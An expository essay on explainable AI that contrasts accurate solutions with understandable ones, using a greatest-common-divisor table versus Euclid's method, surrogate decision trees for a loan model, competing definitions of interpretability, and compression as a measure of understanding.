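# Accurate and Understandable Solutions in Explainable AI

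## What separates an accurate solution from an understandable one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make AI models and their outputs understandable to people. It is needed because of how engineers build most modern models. They gather examples with known answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes down the rules that turn an X-ray into a diagnosis or a loan application into a score, so a model can be right nearly every time while its makers cannot say how it reaches an answer or why the answer is right. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe the main goal of explanations as making a model understandable to its stakeholders, such as doctors who rely on it or loan applicants affected by its outputs.

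A learned model is a way of turning inputs into outputs that a computer has fitted to examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how engineers usually divide these examples into training data, which the computer uses to adjust the model, and test data, which they hold back to check how the model does on new cases. Accuracy is the share of new cases for which the model's output is correct.

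An explanation is information meant to help a person understand a model, one of its outputs, or what the model is about. Understanding is a person's grasp of how something works, shown by what they can predict, explain or do in new cases. (Freeborn uses the word more broadly, to include understanding by machines.) A solution is understandable if a stated audience can come to understand it with reasonable effort. The audience must be stated because the same system may be clear to one user and opaque to another, as *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) points out. Researchers also disagree about what "understandable" should mean.

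### A table of divisors and Euclid's method

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by their greatest common divisor reduces the fraction to its simplest form. For example, dividing the top and bottom of 18/48 by 6 gives 3/8.

A printed table could list the greatest common divisor of every pair of numbers from 1 to 1,000, with a row and a column for each number. All of its million entries would be correct. A reader could find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 by looking up the cell for that pair, which contains 6.

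Euclid's method gets the same answers in a few lines. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then do the same with the smaller number and the remainder, and go on until the remainder is zero. The last number you divided by is the answer. For 48 and 18:

- 18 goes into 48 twice and leaves 12.
- 12 goes into 18 once and leaves 6.
- 6 goes into 12 twice and leaves 0, so the answer is 6.

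The table and the method are equally accurate on pairs up to 1,000, because both are right every time. Yet almost anybody would say the method is the better solution.

One reason is that Euclid's method works for numbers outside the table. The table has no row for 1,071, but the method handles 1,071 and 462 as easily as the smaller pair: the remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 that the method never takes more steps than five times the number of digits in the smaller number. Two hundred-digit numbers therefore need at most 500 divisions, while a table for numbers of that size would need about 10^200 entries. The table also fails within its range if an entry is missing. If the cell for 48 and 18 is torn out, the answer is lost unless somebody notices that the cell for 18 and 48 must hold the same number, which is already a rule.

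The method also comes with a reason why its answers are right. The first step replaces 48 and 18 with 18 and 12. Since 12 is 48 minus two 18s, any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide 12. Since 48 is 12 plus two 18s, any number that divides both 18 and 12 must also divide 48. The two pairs therefore have the same common divisors (1, 2, 3 and 6), and so the same greatest one. The same argument works for every step and every pair. Each remainder is smaller than the one before, so the remainder eventually reaches zero. The table gives no such reason for its answers. Someone who doubted an entry would have to check it by some other means, and would learn nothing about the neighbouring entries by doing so.

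People can teach Euclid's algorithm. A child who can divide with remainders can learn it and then apply it to new pairs of numbers. It also works beyond whole numbers. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, notes that Euclid's *Elements* gives one form for whole numbers in Book VII and another for magnitudes such as line segments in Book X, and that the algorithm works for polynomials as well.

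The few lines still depend on what the reader already knows. Seiller observes that textbook versions leave the reader to fill in the meaning of the minus sign and of "mod", the remainder operation. The child may also carry out every step perfectly without knowing why the answer is right, because the instructions don't include the argument about common divisors, which somebody has to supply separately.

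Freeborn draws a similar contrast between a lookup table, which is accurate because it records every detail, and a compressed description, which uses regularities. On his account, a system that only memorises has no understanding of its subject, even if it is useful within its range. Some researchers go further and propose measuring the difference by the length of the description.

### A learned model that is mostly right

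Learned models usually fall somewhere between the table and the method. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained models for this task on pairs of numbers up to a million. The models were transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Charton's networks received each number as a string of digits and had to produce the digits of the greatest common divisor.

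With numbers written in base 10, the best network was right on 84.7% of random test pairs. But when Charton tested it on about a thousand pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100, it got only 13 of the 100 divisors right.

Both figures are correct, because small divisors are very common. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, and by the standard formula the greatest common divisor is 1, 2, 4 or 5 for about 82% of pairs. A program that always printed 1 would score 61%, and the networks that worked in base 31 did hardly better. In base 420, accuracy rose to 96.8%, with 38 of the 100 divisors right.

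What makes the study useful here is that Charton could say what the networks were doing. Three rules cover nearly all the answers of the base-10 network:

- All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
- The answers that are correct are products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
- For any other pair, the answer is the largest number of that sort that divides the true one.

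For a pair like 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6, the rules predict the answer 2. Charton interprets the network as testing divisibility by looking at the last digits. In base 10, the last digits show whether a number is divisible by 2, 4 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3. He adds that the procedure "is not related to Euclid's algorithm".

Getting more divisors right did not always keep the rules intact. When Charton trained a base-1000 network on equal numbers of every divisor, it eventually got 95 of the 100 right, but its answers had stopped following any simple rules. (It was also at its worst on the commonest divisor, 1, where it was right only 43% of the time.)

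Such models also work over a limited range, unlike Euclid's method, which works on whole numbers of any length. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports that transformers can do arithmetic on numbers only up to two to seven times as long as those they trained on, even with specially designed input formats. Exact answers become rarer as the numbers get longer.

### The model, the output and the world

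"Do you understand it?" can be a question about three different things, and Charton's network shows how far apart they are.

The three rules work rather well for a person who wants to understand the network as a whole, since anyone who knows them can predict its answer to almost any pair, including its mistakes. They do not describe the network's internal workings, because Charton examined only its inputs and outputs.

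A person may instead want to understand one output, such as why the network outputs 2 for 48 and 18. It does so because both numbers are even, only one of them is divisible by 4, and the network cannot detect the common factor 3. This explanation is complete for this pair, and someone could follow it without seeing the rules.

Or the person may care about the model's subject matter, in this case divisors. The three rules don't help with that, because someone who took them for facts of arithmetic would believe that 48 and 18 have no common divisor above 2. Euclid's method and the argument behind it do explain the arithmetic, but you couldn't tell from them that the network answers 2.

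Outside mathematics, people often confuse accurate solutions with understandable ones. A customer refused a loan wants a reason for that particular decision, and Longo and colleagues note that banks must be able to give one. Many popular techniques try to provide such reasons by scoring how much each input contributed to an output. In one case they describe, the scores reveal that an image classifier recognises horses by a copyright watermark that often appears in horse pictures. This is valuable for understanding the model but not for learning about horses. The scores can also only partly explain a single output. If they highlight the teeth in a photograph that a model has labelled "young adult", the viewer still cannot tell whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile mattered.

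Scientists often want to learn about the world from their models. Craven and Shavlik gave this as a motive in the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They argued that a learning system may find relationships in the data that nobody had recognised, and that people can review these discoveries only if they can read what the system has learned.

### Accuracy and fidelity

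Craven and Shavlik's own approach was to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complicated one in a form people can read. Their program, TREPAN, runs cases through a trained network, including some that TREPAN generates, and builds a decision tree from the network's outputs. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction.

A surrogate needs separate scores for accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which it matches the truth, and fidelity is the share on which it matches the network, whether the network is right or wrong. High fidelity is easily mistaken for high accuracy, but the two scores can be far apart.

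Suppose a model sorts cases into two classes and is right on 90 out of 100. A surrogate agrees with it on 95, giving a fidelity score of 95%. Because there are only two classes, the surrogate is right on the other five cases exactly when the model is wrong. The surrogate is therefore right on 85 + 2*w* cases in total, where *w* is the number of those five that the model got wrong. This total ranges from 85, if the model got all five right, to 95, if it got all five wrong. The fidelity score doesn't show where in that range the surrogate falls.

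Craven and Shavlik's results can be read the same way. On a set of 303 heart-disease records, their network was right 84.5% of the time, and the extracted tree agreed with it on 94.1% of test cases. With that level of agreement, the tree's accuracy could have been anything from 78.6% to 90.4%. It was 81.8%, so in every hundred cases the tree was right where the network was wrong once or twice, and wrong where the network was right about four times. Imitating the network was still worthwhile, because a tree that a standard program grew directly from the records was right only 71.0% of the time.

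A simple model can closely match a network's outputs and still predict the real outcome much less accurately. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs with a linear surrogate, a model that approximates the network by adding up weighted inputs. Both were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs, where the network scored 0.87. A linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78 against the true costs, so anyone who wanted a simple account of insurance costs would have done better to use that model than the surrogate.

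The size of that drop, from 0.78 to 0.67, is a little odd. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the cases used to score them, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to be a linear function of the inputs, and better training should have removed that part. The result is good evidence that a faithful surrogate can be a poor guide to the data, but weaker evidence of how poor it usually is.

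Eshbaugh also found the opposite case. He trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate of the network predicted prices less accurately than the network within that group, but more accurately in the richest tenth, which he had left out of training. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in both groups.

Fidelity can also be measured locally. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes testing it only on cases close to the one being explained. A surrogate may pass that test for one loan applicant and still describe the model as a whole poorly.

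A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent how a model produces its answers. Euclid's method agrees with the divisor table on all million pairs, so as a surrogate for the table it scores 100%. But looking up a cell involves no division, so an explanation of the table in terms of remainders would be wrong about where its answers come from. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which uses open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, similarly reports that two models can agree in their predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

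Whether people can understand the surrogate is a separate question. Craven and Shavlik called the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and counted its parts instead. For the heart data, their extracted trees averaged 11.8 branching points, against 17.5 for trees grown directly from the records. But the extracted trees had more symbols in their questions, 20.8 against 17.5. Craven and Shavlik reported no test with human readers, which might have shown which count better reflects comprehensibility. Almost three decades later, Longo and colleagues still listed the evaluation of explanations among the field's open problems. Accuracy and fidelity are easy to score, but neither score measures whether a person understands the solution. It remains unclear what a solution needs besides accuracy for people to understand it, and whether that can be measured.

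## What researchers mean when they call a model understandable

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. To see how the network behaves, an analyst builds a surrogate, a decision tree with 16 leaves (the end points where the tree gives its answer). This tree has 15 yes-or-no questions, and if it is evenly balanced, each applicant passes through four of them. One path might refuse applicants who earn under 30,000, owe more than 10,000, have spent less than two years in their current job and have no savings. As in the earlier example, the network is right on 90 cases out of 100, and the tree's answer matches the network's on 95.

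Researchers would disagree about whether this tree is understandable, and even more about whether it makes the network understandable. Some mean a property of the model, and others mean a change in the person who reads about it. They also disagree about whether a partly false account can give anyone understanding. Some hold that nobody can say whether a model is understandable without specifying the reader and the reader's purpose.

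### A property of the model

Researchers have several words for this property and use them loosely. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, tried to separate them in a glossary:

- *Understandability*: how well a model lets people grasp what it does, without an account of its internal structure.
- *Comprehensibility*: how well a learning program can express what it has learned in a form people can understand.
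- *Interpretability*: the ability to give the meaning of something in terms a person can understand.
- *Explainability*: the presence of a go-between that people can understand and that also represents the model accurately.
- *Transparency*: a model has this if people can understand it by itself, with no go-between.

By these definitions the bank's tree is transparent and the network is not, though the tree may make the network explainable if 95% agreement counts as accurate. The idea of comprehensibility goes back to the AI researcher Ryszard Michalski, who wanted learned results to look like something a human expert might have written, with parts that a reader could take in as single "chunks". The question "Is the income under 30,000?" is one such chunk.

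Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are not quite consistent about what understandability means. In their glossary, they first relate it to how a model works, but a few lines later they define it as the degree to which a person can understand a decision, which can be very different. They also call understandability "two-sided", because it depends on the human as well as the model, and their definition of explainable AI begins "Given an audience". Yet they think it is hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood. They find it easier to measure how much a method simplifies a model, for instance by counting the parameters it removes, so in practice they test the model.

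For transparent models they adopt three categories from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, and each comes with a test of its own.

Simulatability is a person's ability to work out the model's output by hand from its input. The tree is easy to simulate because it reaches an answer after four questions. But simulatability is a matter of degree. A small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so a person with a calculator could work through a case in an afternoon. Lipton therefore denied that trees or linear models are readable simply because of their type. A very deep tree can be harder to work through than a compact network.

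A model is decomposable if people can put into words what each of its inputs, numbers and steps means. They can do this for the questions in a decision tree, but a connection of strength −0.37 between two units in the middle of a neural network has no obvious meaning, even to someone who can calculate with it.

Algorithmic transparency concerns whether people understand how the training procedure arrives at a model. Statisticians can prove that the usual way of fitting a linear model finds the best fit, but they have no comparable proof for deep networks in general. Tree-growing programs follow a simple rule of picking the question that best separates the cases, then doing the same within each branch. In the bank's case, though, the program learned from the network's answers, and nobody can say how the network arrived at them.

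A decision tree can pass all three tests even if its reader learns very little from it. A clerk might follow four questions to an answer all day and never notice which question usually determines the answer.

### What a person can do afterwards

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes renaming the field "understandable AI". He argues that philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true, and that most of what XAI researchers produce does not meet that condition. He would rather judge XAI methods, whatever their form, by whether people gain understanding from them.

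One of his reasons for giving up on true explanations, that nobody can verify the weights in a deep network's hidden layers, is weak. Anyone who has the network's file can read every one of those weights, but people lack an account of what the weights do.

Páez's positive proposal is better. He judges whether people understand something by what they can do successfully. He follows the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that a person understands something if they can tell what would have happened had things been different. Being able to repair, improve or game a system also counts. He contrasts this with merely knowing a cause. In an example he takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student may correctly answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming but have no idea how.

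Researchers can test whether people understand a model by showing them an explanation, giving them new cases, and counting how many outputs they predict correctly. In one experiment that Páez cites, rules helped people name the factor behind a system's advice but not predict its advice in new situations, so the result can depend on the task. Many researchers don't run such tests. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations (statements of what would have changed an output), and only 36 of them included a study with users.

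The bank's tree fits this conception, because a reader can follow another branch and see what a higher income would have changed. Páez goes further and treats correct use of a surrogate as evidence that the person understands the original model. That is too generous, because somebody could use the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network for five applicants in every hundred. If those five are mostly self-employed, the reader may be wrong about nearly every self-employed applicant. A proper test would compare the reader's predictions with the network's decisions.

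Being able to predict is also only one kind of success. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish *comprehension*, which is knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, which is knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short computer program that prints a counting-down song about 99 bottles:

- With shallow comprehension, a reader knows that the program prints the song.
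- With deep comprehension, the reader sees how the counter brings the repetition to an end, and notices that the program will print "1 bottles".
- With shallow enabledness, the reader can make the song start at 77.
- With deep enabledness, the reader can rearrange the program so that the last verse is grammatical.

Comprehension and enabledness don't always occur together. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but often can't explain the difference, while a learner may know the rule and still make mistakes in conversation. However, Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that anyone can develop much enabledness without some comprehension. The child who carries out Euclid's method by rote fits their account, because that child could not adapt the method to line segments.

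Buschmeier and colleagues also imagine a loan applicant who uses a bank's website to ask how the decision would change with a different income or a smaller loan. The applicant gradually learns that small changes to several inputs may work better than a large change to one, and learns to predict the decision. They did not test this case, and they add that their applicant already knows how to interpret such answers, while many real applicants would not.

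People can also believe they have understood when they have not. Buschmeier and colleagues expect this to happen more often with comprehension than with enabledness. That seems plausible, since a person who tries to change the program and fails will usually notice. Researchers therefore have a good reason to set tasks rather than rely on asking readers how well they understood.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed the strictest test of this kind in 1988. He described three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its performance improves with more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong standard adds that people must be able to use what the program states to get better at the task. Practice alone might improve their performance, so the natural comparison is with people who study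 the same examples without seeing what the program learned.

Michie's standard concerns doing the task, while Páez's test concerns predicting the model. Charton's three rules meet Páez's test but not Michie's, because a reader can use them to predict the network's answers but would repeat its mistakes when using them to find common divisors.

The bank's tree could fail in the same way. As calculated earlier, it judges between 85 and 95 of every 100 applicants correctly. If loan officers already get 92 right and the tree gets 88, following it would make their lending decisions worse, even if it helped them predict the network's decisions.

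### Whether a false account can give understanding

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to any use of surrogates like the bank's tree. She argues that in healthcare, criminal justice and other areas where decisions can do serious harm, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, which is likely to prolong bad practice.

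In a passage that Páez quotes, she writes that explanations "must be wrong". Her reason is that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, and then nobody would need the original.

If fidelity means matching outputs, a perfectly faithful surrogate can still differ from the model it explains, as Euclid's method differs from a table of greatest common divisors. But the surrogate does make the original unnecessary. Anyone who has Euclid's method can throw the table away, and if a decision tree agreed with a bank's neural network on every possible applicant, the bank could switch the network off.

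At 95% agreement, the tree and the network reach different decisions for about 50 in every 1,000 applicants. If the network refuses one of these people, the tree's path ends in "approve", so the bank has no reason to offer. For the other 950, the tree supplies a reason, but the network may have based its decision on something else, such as a postcode that tends to go with low income, while the tree uses only income. In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2020) contrasted this with readable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are what the model computes.

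Philosophers who defend surrogates reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T* (*R* is a constant). Physicists derive it from the false assumptions that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another, so its predictions for real gases are slightly off. Yet learning the law helps a student understand why tyre pressure rises on a hot day.

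Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They can make an account short enough to follow and show readers what to ignore. For example, setting the attraction between gas molecules to zero indicates that it hardly matters at ordinary pressures. Sometimes idealisations remove things that do matter, to bring out a single pattern. To explain why vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, biologists use a model of an infinite population that reproduces without sex. These false assumptions make it easier to see how returning favours benefits the bats in the long run. If accounts like these can give understanding, then so can a surrogate, even though it works differently from the network and sometimes gives different outputs.

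Páez takes this side. He borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and holds that a surrogate only has to resemble the network in the functions that matter to its user. His leading example is a set of short lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which he presents as surrogates. But Benjamin Letham, Rudin and two colleagues fitted those lists directly to patient data. The lists make the predictions themselves, so they are examples of what Rudin recommends rather than surrogates.

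The comparison with gases has its limits too. Physicists know that the gas law is inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, but a fidelity score of 95% doesn't show the bank which applicants make up the other 5%. The analyst could find out by comparing the tree and the network on different groups of applicants. A surrogate that came with a list of these exceptions would be much more like the gas law.

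A more important difference is that a bank can replace its network with a simpler model, whereas a physicist cannot replace the gas with a simpler one. Idealisation is a good answer to the claim that a partly false account can't give understanding, but it doesn't explain why the bank should keep a model that needs such an account. Rudin would put the burden of proof on the bank. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Researchers also disagree about how often a similarly accurate interpretable model exists.

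### Audience, language and purpose

*Interpretable Machine Learning* also mentions a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. An engineer looking for faults and a loan applicant need different things from an explanation, and much of the disagreement so far arises because researchers don't specify who should understand the model and for what purpose.

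Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, build this into their definitions. An explanation is a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if there is a representation of it that is accurate, that uses language the audience understands, and that serves the purpose. They then propose a criterion that a developer could try to meet and a regulator could check. The procedure goes roughly like this:

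1. Draw the model as a diagram of operations, with arrows showing where each result goes next.
2. Divide the diagram into parts. For each part, write down a hypothesis about what it does and the evidence for that hypothesis.
3. Write down how the parts combine, again with evidence. Go on combining until one statement covers the whole model from inputs to output.
4. Check that the explanation covers every operation and every combination.

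Suppose one part of a medical model turns a patient's age into a risk score by the formula β₁(age − 50)² + β₀. A developer's hypothesis might be that risk is lowest at 50 and rises on either side. The evidence is the slope of the curve, 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at 50 and increases with age if β₁ is positive, so risk is lowest at 50. When the mathematics is too hard, developers can experiment by removing the part, varying it, recording its outputs for many inputs, or replacing it with something simpler. Merry and colleagues point out that experiments only show that a hypothesis fits the cases developers tried.

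The hypothesis and the evidence may suit different readers. Merry and colleagues give the example of a patient who is told that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart. The patient can understand this without reading the clinical trials, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. Merry and colleagues also conclude that scores for the importance of each input are not explanations by themselves, because they don't describe what the model does with the inputs and are at most evidence for a claim about it.

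People can know every part of a model and still not know its result, so an explanation also needs to cover how the parts combine. For example, if the factor for age is 2 and the factor for blood pressure is 3, the result is 5 when the model adds them and 6 when it multiplies them.

Merry and colleagues applied the whole procedure to PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The model has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Their explanation consists of 12 statements about single predictors, four about groups of predictors such as demographics and treatments, and one about the whole model. The statement about age, for example, is that each extra year raises the risk by 7 or 8%, which roughly doubles it over ten years.

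The researchers wrote their explanation for academics who work with predictive models, so by their own definitions a patient would need another version. They drafted it with generative AI and checked it themselves against the original publications. They also treat readers' acceptance of the paper as evidence that the explanation works, but asking those readers to predict the model's output for new patients would be a much stronger test.

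This procedure is easy for the bank's tree. Each of the 16 paths gets a statement of the form "if the applicant meets these four conditions, refuse", and the path itself is the evidence for that statement. Exactly one path fits any applicant and the answer is at its end, so one sentence is enough to explain how the statements combine.

That sentence would also be true of a tree with 16,000 leaves, and even of the divisor table, in which every cell is a small rule and exactly one cell fits any pair of numbers. The table would therefore satisfy all the formal conditions. For a linear model with 10,000 inputs, however, Merry and colleagues accept that the explanation "all 10,000 add up" is formally valid, but say it would give most audiences no useful information unless the developer could sort the inputs into meaningful groups. By the same reasoning, an enormous tree should fail too. The audience's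 judgement rules these models out, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle how to evaluate whether an explanation is any good.

Merry and colleagues make a weaker argument about neural networks. In the small network with 336 connections, they count 2³³⁶ possible sets of connections, about 10¹⁰¹, and conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. But a large number of possibilities alone doesn't make a search hard. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order a list of 100 names, and a computer can sort it in an instant. A sparse network with 336 connections would have just as many sets, yet they think sparse networks may well be explainable. Their better argument is that sparse connections suggest where one part of a network ends and another begins.

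It is also unclear whether a model that fails the test could still be explainable. Merry and colleagues say their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, which implies that it could. Yet in one definition they call a model inherently explainable "if and only if" it meets the same conditions. The weaker reading is safer, since nobody has shown that meeting these conditions is the only way for a model to be explainable.

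None of this makes the bank's network explainable, because the 16 statements describe only the tree, not the operations inside the network. An analyst could treat the whole network as one part and the tree as a hypothesis about what it does. That hypothesis would be false for one applicant in 20, and the audience would again have to decide whether that is accurate enough.

### Changing the tree

Changing the tree shows most clearly how the definitions differ. Suppose the analyst replaces its plain questions with codes such as "variable 7 below 0.31". A clerk with the coded data can still run the tree by hand and predict the network's output as well as before, so the tree remains simulatable. But it is no longer decomposable, and it could not show an applicant what to do differently. Under Merry and colleagues' definitions, it could still be an explanation for an engineer who knows the codes,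 but not for the applicant.

If the questions stay plain but the tree's agreement with the network falls from 95% to 75%, none of Lipton's properties changes, because they concern the tree alone. But readers who rely on the tree will mispredict the network for one applicant in four, so by Páez's test they understand the network less well, and few people would call such a surrogate true enough. The tree might still meet Michie's standard. It would now judge between 65 and 85 applicants in 100 correctly, and loan officers who get only 60 right unaided could well improve by using it.

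Finally, suppose the bank scraps the network and uses the original tree to make its lending decisions. The tree's questions and leaves are unchanged, but Rudin's objection no longer applies, because each path is now the actual reason for the decision. An applicant can understand exactly why the bank refused the loan, though the tree doesn't show why people with those answers tend not to repay.

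## Conciseness as a measure of whether a solution makes sense

Most of these definitions leave a reader to make the final decision about whether a model makes sense. That is awkward for anyone who builds models automatically, because a person can't judge the model after each adjustment in training. Automatic training requires a number that a computer can calculate.

Researchers have often judged their own results by looking at them and deciding that they make sense. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) complain that the evidence for interpretability is commonly just "this result makes sense to the human reader". They also note that nearly everyone would agree that a decision tree with 5,000 nodes (branching points and leaves) is harder to interpret than a tree with five. Because a computer can count nodes, many researchers treat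 a low count of nodes, or of something similar, as a sign that a model makes sense.

A modest version of this idea is that conciseness is a rough proxy for understandability, useful because it is easy to measure. A bolder version is that to understand something is to have a short description of it, so measuring the description's length also measures the understanding.

### Comprehension as compression

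*On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (Chaitin, 2002) argues that "comprehension is compression". It treats a scientific theory as a computer program and the observations as the program's output. Both are strings of bits, so we can compare their lengths.

In the science review Inference, Chaitin credits Leibniz with seeing that a theory as long as its data is useless, and compares such a theory to covering a ten-dollar debt with another ten-dollar debt. Any data has a theory this long, because a program can contain the data and print it. The printed table of greatest common divisors is one example, while Euclid's method produces the same million entries from a few lines. Chaitin considers the best theory to be the smallest program that outputs the data exactly. If no program is much shorter than the data, Chaitin (2003) calls the data random and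 incomprehensible.

One of these programs can count as a theory even if nobody understands it. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Wilkenfeld focuses instead on the person, proposing that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. Usefulness depends on the context, so knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't count towards understanding logic.

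His main example is a fellow student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less, perhaps the general strategy and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the proof from that. The student is much like somebody whose divisor table has a cell torn out.

Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding is comparative and sets no threshold. His six-year-old daughter understands that he was late because a meeting ran long, even though there is hardly anything in that explanation to compress. His wife understands it better because she has sat through such meetings and could say much more from the same few words. He also requires the description to be accurate, but would drop that requirement if given a good reason.

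A computer might shorten a proof by noticing that certain symbols tend to follow one another, but a person who learned that pattern would understand the proof no better. Wilkenfeld replies that only compression people can use counts as understanding. This is reasonable, but it means that counting bits isn't enough to measure understanding, because somebody still has to find out which short descriptions people can use.

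### What XAI researchers count

Explainable AI mostly uses the modest form. *Unifying VXAI* lists parsimony, or conciseness, as one of seven qualities that researchers want in explanations. The review sorts the automatic metrics from 362 papers into 41 groups. The group for explanation size draws on 51 papers, the third most of any group.

How researchers measure conciseness depends on the type of explanation. If the explanation assigns scores to the model's inputs, they count the inputs with nonzero scores and call the explanation sparse if there are few. For rules, they count the rules or their conditions, and for a tree, they count the nodes or measure the depth. For a formula fitted to patient or loan records, they may count the terms. Some researchers have used the length of a proof about a network to measure how well they understand the network.

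Few of the metrics in the review have a threshold for a good score. Counting features shows that an explanation with five is shorter than one with twelve, but not whether either is short enough.

Most researchers treat brevity as only one part of what makes an explanation good. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) scores explanations of image classifiers on five qualities. One is conciseness, which the paper describes as how brief and direct an explanation is, and three of the others concern agreement with the model.

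In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers with line drawings meant to be intuitive to viewers. They define "intuitive" as simple, coherent and quick to interpret. They compute a sketch's simplicity partly with the mathematics that JPEG XL uses to compress pictures, so simplicity here is almost literally compression. They measure coherence by how well the sketch lines up with the photograph and the relevant concepts, and they assess quickness by testing people under time limits.

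Designers also build length into training. Instead of minimising a model's errors alone, the program minimises

errors + λ × size,

where λ is a number the designer picks to set how many extra errors a smaller model is worth. Lage and colleagues call measures used in this way regularisers, and point out that it isn't clear which to use. They give the choice between fewer nodes and shorter paths as an example. The bank's balanced tree with 16 leaves has 31 nodes and asks every applicant four questions. A lopsided tree with 16 leaves also has 31 nodes, but some applicants would have to answer 15 questions. By one count the trees are equal, and by the other the lopsided one is nearly four times as bad.

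The choice of λ is arbitrary too. Errors and nodes are different units, so somebody has to decide whether removing a node is worth one more error or ten.

### A rule and its exceptions

One solution is to measure the model and its errors in the same unit, as minimum description length does. Wilkenfeld takes this idea from the statistician Peter Grünwald. In its simplest version, a description consists of a hypothesis about the data and whatever else is needed to recover the data exactly from that hypothesis. The best description has the shortest total length.

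Suppose a machine has ten switches, *x*1 to *x*10, and outputs yes or no for each combination of switch positions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If we fix their order, a complete table needs one bit per output, or 1,024 bits.

Now suppose somebody notices that the machine nearly always says yes when *x*3 is on and *x*7 is off, and no otherwise. There are 20 exceptions. We can write this down as follows:

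- Four bits give the number of conditions in the rule, and one bit says whether "and" or "or" joins them.
- Each condition takes five bits, four to name the switch and one to say whether it is on or off. The rule "*x*3 and not *x*7" therefore costs 4 + 1 + 10 = 15 bits.
- Ten bits give the number of exceptions.
- Each exception takes ten bits, one for the position of each switch. The answer itself costs nothing, because it is the opposite of what the rule predicts. Twenty exceptions cost 200 bits.

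The total is 225 bits, less than a quarter of the table, and a reader can recover every answer from it.

| Description | Bits | Wrong answers out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 1,024 | 0 |
| Rule with its 20 exceptions | 225 | 0 |
| Rule alone | 15 | 20 |
| "Always no" | 5 | between 236 and 276 |

Without the exceptions, the rule is right on 98% of settings, takes 15 bits, and is easier to remember, but nobody can tell which 20 answers are wrong or whether they matter. If all 20 fall among the 256 settings where the rule predicts yes, then about one yes in 13 is false and every no is correct, which somebody who uses the machine's yes answers would want to know.

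The exceptions may also have a pattern. Suppose 16 of them are exactly the settings with six particular switches in particular positions. A second rule with six conditions takes about 35 bits and replaces 160 bits of exceptions. Someone who had discarded the exceptions could not find this rule. Under the two-part code, a further rule is worth adding when it takes fewer bits than the exceptions it removes.

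The table can be compressed only if it contains a pattern. If coin tosses had determined the machine's answers, the rule would be wrong on about 512 settings, and listing them would take 5,120 bits, five times the size of the table.

Parsimony metrics in XAI generally measure only the 15 bits and leave the 20 errors to a separate fidelity score. Reporting two numbers is fine, but if a designer shortens a rule and lets the errors grow, the length score alone would show an improvement, even though the designer has moved information out of the description without compressing it.

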